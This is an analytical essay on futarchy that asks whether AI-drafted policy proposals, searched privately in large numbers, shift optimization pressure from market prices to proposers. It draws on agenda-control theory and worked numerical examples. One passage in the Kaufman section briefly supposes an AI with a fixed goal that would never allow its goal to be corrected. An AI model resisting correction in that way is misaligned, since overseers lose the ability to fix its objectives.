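# AI-Generated Policy Proposals in Futarchy: Who Does the Optimizing, and Whether Limits on Proposals Help

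## How futarchy decides and where its proposals come from

Futarchy is a form of government in which elected representatives define an official measure of national welfare and betting markets decide which policies would raise it. Voters and their representatives still say what they want, but people with money at stake take over predicting how to get it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed and named futarchy. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007) describes the design at length; it began as a draft in 2000 and appeared in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013.

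Hanson argues that democracies adopt bad policies largely because they gather information badly. In Hanson's view, somebody often knows, or could find out, that a policy will hurt most voters, but that knowledge isn't used in the decision. Hanson expects speculative markets to do better because anyone who knows more than the current price reflects can make money by correcting it. Hanson's evidence includes a count in which betting markets beat major national polls 451 times out of 596 at predicting US presidential elections. The statistician Andrew Gelman thought this comparison a little misleading because a poll is a snapshot of opinion and not a forecast (*Questions about Futarchy*, 2005). The design also needs a way to settle the bets, so Hanson assumes that people can tell, after the fact, a rich and happy nation from a poor and miserable one.

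Traders in a futarchy market can judge only the policies that someone proposes. Hanson's design mostly leaves open who writes those policies and how many drafts they try first. These questions matter more once AI systems can draft policies in very large numbers.

### A decision market, with numbers

A decision market is a pair of markets. One estimates an outcome if the government adopts a proposal, and the other estimates the same outcome if it does not. The operator cancels all bets in the market whose condition is not met.

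In *An Introduction to Futarchy*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives an example in which the measure is GDP ten years from now and the proposal is "bail out the banks." Traders buy and sell two tokens for two weeks. Each token pays $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP at the end of the ten years, but the "yes" token pays only if the bailout goes ahead, and the "no" token only if it doesn't. The "yes" token averages $24.94 and the "no" token $26.20, so traders expect GDP to be $24.94 trillion with the bailout and $26.20 trillion without it. Expected GDP is $1.26 trillion lower with the bailout, so the government rejects the proposal.

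Everyone who traded "yes" tokens now gets their money back. The "no" trades stand. If GDP turns out to be $27 trillion, someone who paid $26.20 for a "no" token collects $27.00 and is 80 cents ahead, at the expense of whoever sold it. If GDP turns out to be $25 trillion, the buyer loses $1.20. (Buterin writes that holders collect $26.20 apiece, which would happen only if the forecast came out exactly right.)

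The cancellation makes the comparison possible. If the bailout doesn't happen, nobody can observe what GDP would have been with it, so nobody could settle a bet on that. But a "yes" trade counts only if the bailout happens, so a trader deciding what to pay for the token should consider only futures with a bailout, and the price then reflects only those futures.

Hanson gets the same result with a slightly different contract. He scales the welfare measure M to lie between 0 and 1 and lets N be the event that the government adopts the new policy. Traders exchange an asset that pays M dollars if N happens for some fraction of an asset that pays $1 if N happens. A trader should value the first at p(N) × E[M | N], the chance of adoption times the expected measure given adoption, and the second at p(N), so the ratio of the two is E[M | N]. If adoption has a 20% chance and traders expect a score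 of 0.60 given adoption, the assets are worth 12 cents and 20 cents, and the ratio is 0.60. If the chance of adoption doubles, they are worth 24 and 40 cents, and the ratio is still 0.60. The ratio is therefore a forecast that does not depend on how likely the policy is to pass, and it can be compared with E[M | Q], the same forecast under the status quo Q.

### The basic rule

In the simplest national version, one market always estimates welfare under the status quo, each new proposal gets a market of its own, and a proposal becomes law when its market clearly shows the higher figure. Hanson then works through thirty-three objections and ends with a more careful version, which the October 2007 text calls Futarchy's Basic Rule. Under it, a valid proposal becomes law immediately when both of these conditions hold:

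- A valid market clearly estimates that national welfare, as the law defines it today, would be higher if the government approves the policy than if it does not.
- No valid market clearly estimates that, if the government approves the policy, national welfare would be lower as the law will define it after a set delay, for example a year.

The new law overrides any conflicting law except the constitution. It ranks one level below the basic rule, so traders can use that rule to approve other sets of rules under it. If the basic rule required a price difference to last a year, traders could approve a regime in which one lasting a week is enough.

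The rule depends on what counts as "clearly" and "valid". Hanson does not want policy to follow brief price fluctuations, so one sample threshold in the 2007 text requires the price difference to be at least twice the bid-ask spread (the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers will take), averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. A valid policy names a short window in which the market can approve it, and states what people must do to comply and which older policies it replaces. It may not violate constitutional guarantees such as a bill of rights, or "substantially and systematically influence how welfare is defined or measured". Courts rule on whether a proposal meets these tests.

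Proposals may not change how welfare is measured, because traders are paid according to the published number. Hanson says traders would approve a policy that raised the number by altering the statisticians' methods as readily as one that made the country better off. Elected representatives therefore decide on changes to the definition. If a treaty committed two countries to count each other's welfare, Hanson would have the representatives decide on the new weights and the markets judge the rest of the treaty.

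The second condition, the delayed-definition veto, deals with mistakes in the definition itself. In Buterin's example, the measure is plain GDP, and the market might favor paying huge subsidies to people and businesses abroad to move in, perhaps funded by a one-time 99% tax on capital. Measured output would rise, but few residents would welcome the policy. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who sees the problem can bet that representatives will fix the definition within the year and that the policy will score badly on the fixed version. If traders put enough money behind that bet, the proposal fails.

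This device stops only the flaws that traders can spot beforehand and that representatives would fix before the delay runs out. A flaw that nobody notices, or that a majority is happy to live with, gets past both markets. Hanson accepts another drawback, which is that representatives with private knowledge of coming changes to the definition gain some power over policy. Buterin worries that a government that had to patch its measure and reverse its policies too often would become an ordinary democracy again.

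### Value, metric and price

Much of the argument about futarchy turns on quantities that are easy to run together. Value (V) is what people care about, including whatever the official measure leaves out. The metric (M) is the official measure, as the agencies will record it after the fact. The price signal (P) is the market's estimate of how much a proposal would change the metric:

P = E[M | adopted] − E[M | not adopted]

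In the bailout example, P was minus $1.26 trillion. The government acts on P. The market pays traders according to M, and no one is paid according to V.

P can differ from the true effect on M. One cause is thin trading. A subtler one is that a conditional price measures what tends to accompany a decision, which may not be what the decision causes. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay critical of the scheme, explains cancelled bets with the example of Tesla's chair, who is wondering whether to fire Elon Musk and sets up one market on the share price if Musk goes and another if he stays. Hanson discusses much the same case. Suppose a board knows things about its chief executive that traders do not. Its decision to keep the chief executive would then be news about the company, and the "keep" price would include that news along with the effect of keeping them. Hanson's remedy is to have the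 insiders trade or to base the decision directly on the prices, and in either case to fix a short period in which the decision can happen. This removes the board's hidden knowledge from the choice, but critics of futarchy doubt that it removes every such distortion.

M can also fail to track V because of the Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure stops tracking what it stands for once people make choices to maximize it. For example, school test scores are a fair guide to how much children have learned when nobody's pay depends on them. Once a school pays its teachers by the scores, teachers drill the test and neglect other material, so a class can get better marks without knowing more.

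Hanson acknowledges this problem and describes measured welfare as real welfare plus some error, so a policy can raise the measure by raising either one. The easier it is for policies to push the error in one direction, the more harm a crude measure can do. The bar on tampering with measurement does little to prevent this. For example, a policy of drilling pupils for a test changes neither the test nor the marking, so a court would have no grounds for calling it invalid.

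So futarchy depends mostly on a good definition of M. Hanson starts with a modest one, a long-run average of the square root of GDP, with future years discounted by a few percent annually. The square root makes an extra dollar count for less in a rich year than in a poor one. Representatives could then add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness. They could even include the beauty of city centers by having several independent commissions rank the centers and using the median ranking as the official one.

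A noisy measure of this kind would be a poor basis for a teacher's pay, because teachers dislike risk and much of their effort is invisible. Hanson argues that traders are close to indifferent to risk and put no relevant hidden effort into their estimates, so there is no reason to leave anything that matters out of M, however roughly the agencies measure it. This seems reasonable for traders, but it does not cover the people who write the proposals, whose work before submission is the kind of hidden effort that worried Hanson about teachers.

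### Who writes the proposals

Hanson illustrates futarchy at three scales, and the source of the proposals changes as the scale grows. In a company, the charter sets one standing question for the market, whether the shares would be worth more if the board dumped the chief executive that quarter. In a central bank, three markets run each week, on whether to raise interest rates, lower them or leave them alone. In both cases someone has fixed the options in advance, and the market only has to rank them. A national government has no such list, because any law that anyone can write down is a candidate. For this case, the 2007 text provides for "some official process for proposing new policies", perhaps with a fee.

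In the later, more specific design, conservative base-level rules would settle who may propose and on what terms. Hanson's sample version admits anyone who pays. A proposal can name its own interpreter, as a contract names an arbitrator. Hanson also notes that an unclear proposal might be sincere but sloppy, or might be an attempt to slip in something that would fail if stated plainly. In either case, traders have to average over the likely readings. The design doesn't address how a proposer (the person, organization or AI system that puts a policy before the markets) arrives at a draft, or how many other drafts that proposer discarded.

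The size of a proposal isn't fixed either. One stadium affects national welfare too little to show up in market prices, so Hanson suggests proposing a policy for all stadiums, for instance one that approves any stadium markets expect to raise a measure of regional welfare. A successful proposal can create a smaller futarchy with a narrower metric and its own stream of proposals. This avoids the noise in the national price, but each smaller futarchy also needs somebody to decide which proposals it considers.

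In a November 2005 blog post written after a lunch with Hanson, Gelman asked how anyone would decide which policies get a market, since there could be thousands or millions to compare. He thought the fee in Hanson's draft would probably shut out a lot of people, and he wondered whether the system would need something like primary elections to narrow the field. He also asked what would happen if the markets approved two conflicting proposals, a problem that would get worse with thousands of them.

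Hanson replied in the comments that the simplest approach is "to implement the first proposal to reach the threshold of approval." Traders could then consider whether to also approve related proposals or to cancel the first. He mentioned that more elaborate, combinatorial markets could let traders express a view on the best package of proposals.

Under the simple approach, suppose the metric is forecast at 100. Proposal A would raise it to 101 and proposal B to 103, but the country cannot have both. A reaches the threshold first and becomes law. B now has to beat 101 instead of 100, so traders can still approve it and replace A. This does little harm if A is easy to undo. But if the government has already spent money or poured concrete for A, B may no longer be worth 103, and the country may be left with the worse policy because its author was quicker.

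Buterin's design for a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO (a body that runs on blockchain software and whose members hold its tokens), handles conflicts between proposals differently. In each round, anyone may propose where a batch of new tokens should go. Each proposal gets its own market, and after about two weeks the proposal with the highest average price wins. A proposal therefore has to beat all its rivals in the round, whereas under Hanson's approach it only has to meet the approval threshold before they do. The winner still has to be one of the proposals people submitted.

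Hanson gave Gelman a less detailed answer about how to choose among the millions of proposals in the first place. He called such matters free parameters and repeated the paper's general advice to start with conservative rules and let traders approve looser ones. That may well be sensible, but it is circular, because somebody must first propose the looser rules.

### Futarchy in use

No country has adopted futarchy, but crypto organizations have adopted a simplified form called asset futarchy, in which the metric is the market price of the organization's own token or share. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026), a post on an Ethereum research forum, defines it as a system in which a proposal passes if conditional markets predict that the token will be worth more if it passes than if it fails. The post's examples add a 2% hurdle, so if the "fail" price is $1.00, the "pass"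 price must be at least $1.02. Asset futarchy has no elected representatives to define welfare, and this definition has no counterpart to Hanson's delayed-definition veto.

The main example is MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023 and now also helps new projects raise money and govern themselves the same way. In *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, Galaxy, a market maker for MetaDAO's token, called MetaDAO the first at-scale use of futarchy in governance. The scale is still small. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counted eight futarchy projects launched through MetaDAO by the end of 2025, up from two a quarter earlier, and $3.6 million of trading on proposals in the quarter. In late July 2026, Blockworks Research put the market value of MetaDAO's token at $108 million in *Futarchy everywhere*, and reported that MetaDAO's revenue had fallen by close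 to 80% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. A newer venture, Umia, was copying the model on Ethereum and Base but had not yet announced a completed fundraising.

These organizations have had to decide for themselves who controls the list of proposals. In its disclosure in Blockworks' *MetaDAO* (2026), MetaDAO says that all decisions go through futarchy and lists Hanson as an adviser paid in tokens. According to the same disclosure, MetaDAO's service company directs a shared wallet that can remove or cancel proposals, though MetaDAO plans to give up such administrative powers eventually. At Spark, another crypto operator, only the company could open a decision market on the tokens it calls idea coins. Spark's draft *Decentralizing Decision Markets on Idea Coins* proposes to let anyone open one who has held 50,000 of a related token for at least three days, with one active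 market at a time for each coin.

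## Whether proposers or prices do the optimizing

Traders can judge only the proposals that someone submits, so the outcome can be no better than the best of those proposals, however accurate the forecasts are. Suppose a country's metric stands at 100 and a clever rewrite of its land-use laws would raise it to 110, but the only drafts anyone submits would raise it to 101 and 103. With perfectly accurate prices, the country adopts the second draft and reaches 103. If a better drafter submits the clever rewrite, the country adopts that instead and reaches 110, with no improvement in the accuracy of prices.

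This ceiling is the main reason to think the pressure to maximize the metric comes mostly from search, meaning generating and comparing candidate policies to find high-scoring ones. Counting how much selection each side does makes the argument more precise.

### Counting selection in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed measuring optimization in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes by how much somebody prefers them, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that person got. The amount of optimization is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. If half of the possible outcomes are at least as good, the score is 1 bit. A quarter gives 2 bits, and a thousandth gives about 10.

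A proposer who draws N drafts at random from a large pool and submits the best will typically submit one in about the top 1/N of the pool. That is log2(N) bits of selection, or a little over 3 bits for ten drafts, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. The verdict on the submitted draft adds at most one bit, because it chooses between two outcomes, the new policy and the status quo.

The figure of 20 bits is too low in one respect, because log2(N) measures only the selection among finished drafts. A competent drafter does a huge amount of selection before finishing even one. Yudkowsky points out that getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries. Each extra bit of selection among finished drafts requires twice as many drafts, so going from a million to a billion adds only 10 bits.

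The count also depends on who compares the drafts. If all million went to market and each got its own price, the traders would do the comparing, and the 20 bits would be credited to them. A proposer with an AI system would more likely score the drafts first, using a model of what traders will pay, and submit only the winner. This is private search, meaning search done before submission, so that traders see only the drafts that survive it. Here they would see one draft, with no record of the other 999,999.

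Producing many drafts does not by itself amount to much selection, though. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes 1,000 deliberations in which AI agents, drawing on simulated human personas, worked out policies for governing swarms of AI agents. The agents produced sensible ideas, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, but the personas were so easy to satisfy that every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers got more varied results only when they made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. A search needs a score that separates good drafts from bad ones, and in futarchy prices provide it.

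### What prices contribute

Proposers know during their search that a verdict is coming and what it will depend on, but the one-bit count treats the verdict as arriving only after the search is over. *Issues with Futarchy*, an essay Lizka wrote during an internship at Rethink Priorities, describes hypothetical colleges that care only about their place in an official ranking. They pay people to apply, so as to look more selective, and hire random people as faculty to teach one small class each. The colleges, rather than the ranking committee, think up these tricks, but they wouldn't bother without the ranking.

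Hanson attributes the pressure to traders. In the 2007 text, under the heading "Decisions Would Magnify Measurement Errors", he writes that "speculators should raise measured welfare as much as possible", partly by raising the error in the measure. The passage doesn't mention proposers. Traders need a written proposal to approve, but they can write one themselves. A trader who knows of a good policy that nobody has submitted can submit it and bet on it. That trader is then also a proposer, so part of the disagreement is about what to call one person doing two jobs.

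Trading profits can therefore pay for some of the search, although perhaps not much. Hanson concedes that someone who backs an unpopular proposal earns little while other traders keep its price too low for adoption, because the operator cancels bets on proposals that aren't adopted. He suggests trying the idea somewhere smaller first, or using the same insight to bet on policies that are more likely to pass. He also argues that any government that learns from crude welfare statistics risks responding to their errors, and that businesses seem to manage similar problems with the targets they set for staff. The comparison with existing institutions is fair, but a plant manager can try only a few ways of hitting a target, so the experience of businesses is weak evidence about a search through a million options.

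Proposers also learn from prices what will pass. A verdict carries at most one bit, but the price behind it carries more, up to 10 bits if traders can distinguish a thousand levels of P. After a few hundred proposals, anyone can fit a model to the record and use it to score new drafts privately. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a position paper about AI agents in finance, makes the related argument that better trading agents improve markets only under suitable rules. In its simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rules.

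*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg, 2018) gives the best formal support for this side. In its model, a principal delegates a search to an agent with different preferences. The agent examines n candidates in private and proposes one. The principal announces a threshold in advance and accepts the proposal only if its value to the principal reaches that threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, the principal gets, on average, at least a fixed share of the value they would have got by examining all n candidates themselves. The proof relies on prophet inequalities, which concern a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. By taking the first prize that reaches a suitable cutoff, the gambler gets, on average, at least half of what a prophet who foresaw every prize would get.

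A numerical example shows how much a threshold can do. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates whose value to the principal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent's preferences are unrelated to that value.

- With no threshold, the agent proposes a personal favorite, which is worth 0.5 to the principal on average.
- With a threshold of 0.99, about ten candidates qualify. The agent proposes a favorite from among those ten, and it is worth 0.995 on average.

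The principal gave only one yes-or-no answer, yet the outcome is in the top hundredth by the principal's own standard, which takes more than 6 bits of selection. So a rule that proposers know in advance can direct far more selection than the information in a yes-or-no answer. Later papers listed in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) extend the idea to an agent who proposes a package of several items. They find that the principal can still secure a fixed share of the best result under a broad class of limits on what a package may contain.

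Futarchy's usual threshold is much lower than 0.99, because a proposal only has to be clearly better than the status quo. If half of all drafts would pass that test, the threshold in the example is 0.5 and the average result is 0.75. This is one bit of selection, matching the simple count, and the agent uses the rest of its search to suit its own tastes. In Buterin's design, where the highest-priced proposal in each round wins, proposers also have to outscore their rivals, so they put more of their effort into raising the score.

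### Weak and strong search, accurate and noisy prices

A simple model can put both contributions on one scale. Suppose the true effects of possible drafts on the metric follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. A weak search considers ten drafts, and a strong search considers a million. An accurate price equals the draft's true effect. A noisy price adds an error with a standard deviation of three points, so its correlation with the true effect is only 0.32. Proposers can predict prices, including the errors, and submit the draft that will get the highest price.

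The average effect on the metric is then the correlation times the expected maximum of N draws from the bell curve. This expected maximum is 1.54 for ten draws and 4.86 for a million.

| | Accurate prices | Noisy prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak search (10 drafts)** | +1.54 points | +0.49 points |
| **Strong search (1,000,000 drafts)** | +4.86 points | +1.54 points |

The metric rises a lot only when strong search is combined with accurate prices. With strong search and noisy prices, it rises no more than with weak search and accurate prices, because selection then mostly favors drafts that traders overrate. The winning draft's price would indicate a gain of about 15 points, ten times the actual gain. Traders who knew how unreliable their estimates were would lower all such prices toward zero, which would correct the forecast, but the same draft would still win.

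The result for noisy prices depends on the assumption that proposers can foresee the errors. If the errors are random and proposers know the true effects, a proposer does best to submit the draft with the largest true effect. A draft with a true effect of 4.86 points still gets a positive price about 95% of the time, so the search still optimizes the metric strongly. Noisy prices therefore weaken the effect of a strong search mainly when traders make predictable mistakes, or when proposers know no more about the policy than traders do.

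The two factors multiply, so the result cannot be attributed mainly to either one. If prices had no correlation with the metric, a million drafts would achieve nothing. With a perfectly accurate market but only one random draft, the power to reject the draft if it was harmful would add 0.40 points on average, compared with 4.86 points when the same market is combined with a strong search.

The claim that proposers do the optimizing works better as a claim about what is likely to change. A correlation cannot go above one, while the number of drafts has no obvious limit and AI makes each draft easier to produce. But search has steeply diminishing returns in this model. A 100,000-fold increase in drafts multiplies the effect by 3.2, and so does raising the correlation from 0.32 to 1. The returns fall off more slowly if a few drafts have much larger effects than a bell curve allows. So where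 prices are already accurate, additional optimization pressure comes mainly from search. In a thinly traded market, better prices might easily matter more than more drafts.

### What a lone proposer can get

The model assumes that proposers want the highest price they can get. A proposer with other aims needs only a price high enough to get the proposal adopted. Political scientists have studied this situation for decades and call it agenda control.

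*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes a committee that proposes a spending plan voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect. A committee that wants the largest possible budget will propose the largest one that a majority prefers to the fallback. In the paper's example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will accept. If it is bad enough, the department can win approval for a budget that every voter thinks is too large.

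Evidence from Oregon supports the theory. School districts there had to ask voters to approve their budgets, and the fallback if voters refused was often zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept the fallback at the previous year's spending or above. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

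The result carries over to futarchy if the majority vote becomes a test of whether P is clearly above zero. Suppose a lone proposer has three drafts:

- a tax reform that raises the metric by 5 points and does nothing for the proposer;
- a building program that raises it by 1 point and gives the proposer's firm a large contract;
- a monopoly license that lowers it by 1 point and makes the firm even richer.

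The proposer submits the building program. Traders can't hold out for the tax reform because they don't know it exists. The proposer may have searched through a million drafts, but mostly for private gain, so the metric rises by only 1 of the 5 points available. A strong search therefore raises the metric a lot only if something makes proposers care about the score beyond the pass mark, such as a payment that rises with the score or competition from a rival proposer.

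Romer and Rosenthal trace the committee's power to "barriers to entry" in drawing up alternatives, but leave open whether competition among proposers would remove it. Futarchy lets anyone who pays any required fee submit a proposal, so in principle a rival can submit the tax reform, even after the building program has passed. If many people have good AI drafting tools, each proposer has to give up private benefits to stay ahead of the others, and more of the search goes into raising the metric. If one firm has much better tools than everyone else, it is closer to the committee's position. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes a risk that, in crypto organizations, a few parties might determine the exact form of a futarchy decision and the values built into it, even if the members approve it in a routine vote.

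A more famous result about agendas does not apply here. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority votes on policies that differ in several ways at once. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such cycles can generally be expected to include virtually every policy, so a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, infer that one person who controls the agenda can almost always get the outcome that person wants, but also show that moving the result toward the center is much easier than moving it away.

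A single metric rules out such cycles, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The delayed-definition veto doesn't change this, since every replacement still has to raise the metric as the law defines it today. Errors in prices could produce a cycle, which is another reason to require a clear margin. Cycles are more likely in the vote on the metric's definition, because representatives have to weigh income against lifespan, leisure and the environment. Hanson thinks better-informed voters might make such instability worse, and suggests having a slow-moving legislature with staggered terms define the metric.

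McKelvey's 1976 argument assumes that voters never look ahead. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues drop that assumption in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023). In their model, an agenda setter makes one proposal per round for a fixed number of rounds, choosing each after seeing the earlier votes, and voters foresee what will follow. The paper calls a situation "manipulable" if, for any policy other than the setter's favorite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues find that, given enough rounds, the setter gets their favorite policy in every equilibrium if and only if the situation is manipulable.

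Their example has four policies, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z from best to worst. Majorities prefer y to z, x to y, w to x, and z to w. Starting from z, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and all three pass. Voters approve y because they can see that the process will end at w if they do and at x if they don't, and a majority prefers w to x.

This depends on the majority's ranking having a cycle. Ali and colleagues note that without one, the situation is manipulable only if the top-ranked policy is already the setter's favorite. Scores can't form a cycle, so in futarchy a lone proposer is sure of getting their favorite from any starting point only if that policy also has the highest score. A sequence of proposals doesn't help, because the proposer can begin with their favorite among the policies that beat the status quo. Any later replacement must score higher still, so it was already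 available at the start and the proposer liked it less. The proposer can therefore do no better than the single best offer that Romer and Rosenthal described.

Ali and colleagues also show that a setter who can attach transfers or pork-barrel spending to proposals gains full control under any voting rule that gives no voter a veto. This result doesn't apply to futarchy either, because the metric works like a voter with a veto. A proposer can still attach a private benefit to a useful policy, as in the building program, as long as the whole package raises the metric.

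### Kaufman's question

In *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* (2015), the blogger Jeff Kaufman imagined a powerful optimizer working to raise a metric that seemed to match people's values. The easiest ways to raise the metric might be the ones that made it stop matching those values. Kaufman was confused that people who warned about this in AI often favored futarchy, which also defines a measure of value and sets an indifferent optimizer to work on it.

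Kaufman's example in the discussion that followed was GDP, which counts only paid work. If two parents each look after their own child, GDP doesn't change, but if each pays the other to do it, GDP goes up. Kaufman expected that a strong enough push to raise GDP would put pressure on all the small tasks of daily life to become paid work. *Issues with Futarchy* gives a cruder example, a law making people spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills, which "would pass if proposed". Kaufman's example is sounder, because national accounts leave out gifts. The condition "if proposed" matters because, when people draft the proposals, somebody has to think of such a law, write it and be willing to submit it.

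Readers who replied to *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* gave several reasons to worry less about futarchy, and AI drafting affects them differently. One was that futarchy has fewer degrees of freedom than an AI. This is still true when a company puts one standing question to the market. But at national scale, the practical limit has been how many laws people can think of and draft. AI removes much of that limit, although a policy still has to work through the law and respect the constitution.

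Another reply was that futarchy moves at human speed. The market still would, because faster drafting doesn't shorten averaging periods or veto delays. But an AI system can search privately before those periods begin, so it can select each proposal from far more candidates even if no law passes sooner. It can also have a new proposal ready whenever the market is free.

Readers also expected people to ignore ridiculous results. Under Hanson's rule, an approved proposal becomes law immediately, and courts can stop it only on limited grounds. *Issues with Futarchy* lists the lack of sanity checks among the scheme's main faults. A general power to overrule the market would help with blatant cases, but a proposer with a million drafts can discard whatever looks absurd and keep something that scores nearly as well. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that if traders expect people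 to step in, prices no longer show what a policy would cause. For example, if officials cancel policies whenever bad news arrives, the "yes" price reflects only the cases in which no bad news came, so the policy looks better than it is.

One reader contrasted futarchy's transparency with the black box of a superintelligent AI. Futarchy's prices and proposals would be public. But if the proposer searches privately, the draft may be chosen from all the alternatives inside an AI system that nobody outside the proposer's office can examine.

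The strongest reply is that representatives can keep correcting the metric, whereas an AI with a fixed goal might never allow it. They keep that power when AI drafts the proposals, and the rules forbid proposals that would interfere with it. But they may correct the metric too late. Hanson already worried that the democratic side might be too slow to prevent harm from decisions that are hard to undo, and a stronger search could find flaws in the metric faster than a legislature can agree on how to fix them.

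Another participant proposed moving human judgment to the end of the process. Whoever set a goal would decide after the deadline whether it had been met, and could refuse to count it as met if the policy satisfied the wording but not the intent. This doesn't require anyone to keep up with the search for policies. But traders would then forecast the judge's decision, and proposers would have reason to look for policies that please the judge.

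## What proposers are paid to look for

A proposer can use a powerful search to find policies that score well on the metric or policies that bring private gain, and will probably look for whichever kind pays more. Proposers can make money in three ways: from an official reward for approval, from trading on their own proposal, and from benefits written into the policy.

### Rewards for approval

One sample rule in the 2007 text pays proposers ten times their fee if their proposal is approved. The payment is the same however much the policy raises the metric, so it gives proposers no reason to improve a draft that would already pass. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson later suggested paying a fraction of the market's estimate of the proposal's value, perhaps a third. He would start the fraction low and raise it gradually, to avoid overpaying for easy and obvious proposals.

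Paying a lone proposer a share of the gain can change what they submit. The proposer in the earlier example had a tax reform worth 5 points and a building program worth 1 point that also brought their firm a contract. With a one-third share, the tax reform earns them the value of 1.67 points, and the building program earns them the value of 0.33 points plus the contract. They will submit the tax reform if the contract is worth less than 1.33 points. AI makes drafts so cheap that a tiny share would cover the cost of finding them, but it doesn't change the contract's value. If a government cut the share because search had become cheap, it might get the building program again.

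The reward depends on P, the market's estimate, so a draft that traders overrate pays as well as a good one. In the earlier model of strong search and noisy prices, the winning draft's price indicated a gain of about 15 points, but the true average gain was about 1.5. A reward of a third of the estimated gain would be 5 points, more than three times what the country gained. Waiting for the official figures wouldn't solve this, because nobody can observe what the metric would have been without the policy.

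### Trading on one's own proposal

A trader who holds a bet until it settles is paid according to M. Suppose other traders value the "yes" token at 101 and the proposer knows the policy will bring M to 105. Each token the proposer buys at 101 should earn 4 if the policy passes.

Proposers make this profit by knowing more than other traders, so they can gain by withholding information for a while. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* explains that a proposer with a good plan may leave out its best details, buy while skeptics underrate it, and reveal the details later. Someone with a bad plan can then be just as vague without looking suspicious.

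The post's example is a request for $750,000 to pay for exchange listings and market-making, on terms that stay confidential until approval. The package is worth $150,000. The proposer holds the "pass" price at $1.02, and a skeptic considers selling a million "pass" tokens at that price. The skeptic makes $26,000 if the package is as bad as it looks, but loses $60,000 if the hidden terms are excellent. A skeptic who puts the chance of excellent terms at 40% expects to lose $8,400 on the trade, and so doesn't sell, despite thinking the proposal is probably bad.

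*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen. The operator cancels bets on the option that isn't chosen, so traders may want the option they know most about to be chosen. Hanson agrees that this would be a problem with a single trader or a cartel, but finds it hard to take seriously when many traders compete. His view seems right for a proposal that many people have studied, but less convincing when one proposer has privately compared a million drafts and nobody else understands the one they submitted.

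### Unresolved details and decision selection bias

A proposer can also gain from a detail that is still unsettled when trading starts. In another of the post's examples, someone asks a crypto organization for $600,000 to run a growth campaign. The campaign may or may not include a joint promotion with a major exchange. With the promotion, which has a 20% chance, the campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders. Without it, the campaign is worth $100,000. The expected result is therefore a loss:

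0.2 × $1,200,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 − $600,000 = −$280,000

In the example, $300,000 of value moves the token price by 1%. If the organization were certain to run the campaign, the "pass" token would be worth about $0.99, against $1.00 for "fail", and the proposal would miss the 2% hurdle. But a "pass" bet counts only if the proposal passes, and traders expect that to happen mainly if the exchange signs up. If it does, the campaign gains $600,000 and the token is worth $1.02. Traders may therefore bid the "pass" price up toward $1.02 before anyone knows whether the exchange will sign.

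This is decision selection bias, the gap between a conditional price and a decision's true effect, which also appeared in the example of the board and its chief executive. Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates it with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organizer reveals which way B lands a day before the markets close, then flips the coin with the higher price and cancels bets on the other. Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment. Before the reveal, traders priced B well above A, even though A was slightly more likely to land heads, because bets on B would count only if B turned out to be a coin that always landed heads.

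In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the coin result but thinks organizations can avoid the problem. It arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. His earlier remedy, a short, fixed decision period, is meant to prevent that sequence. If nobody knows when the decision should come, he would hold a new market at each possible time, with "wait" as one of the options. Traders would then compare approving the campaign now, rejecting it, and waiting to hear from the exchange. Approving it now loses $280,000 on average, so they should favor waiting. This works less well if the proposer can choose to release the news while prices are being measured.

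With the post's numbers, though, the proposer has little room to exploit this effect. The "pass" price reaches $1.02 only if every campaign that passes has the exchange on board. If one in ten didn't, the correct price would be about $1.016 and the proposal would fail. If the "pass" price is right on average, campaigns that pass at $1.02 gain the organization 2% on average, because the price is a forecast for those cases. The organization loses when a high early price lifts the average price above the hurdle and the exchange then declines. The post calls the effect self-limiting.

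In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson constructs a worst case in which the bias reverses the right decision about a chief executive, then varies the assumptions and finds that the problem is rare overall. This is reassuring if proposals arrive more or less at random, but less so if proposers search for the exceptions, because a proposer with a million drafts can find rare cases.

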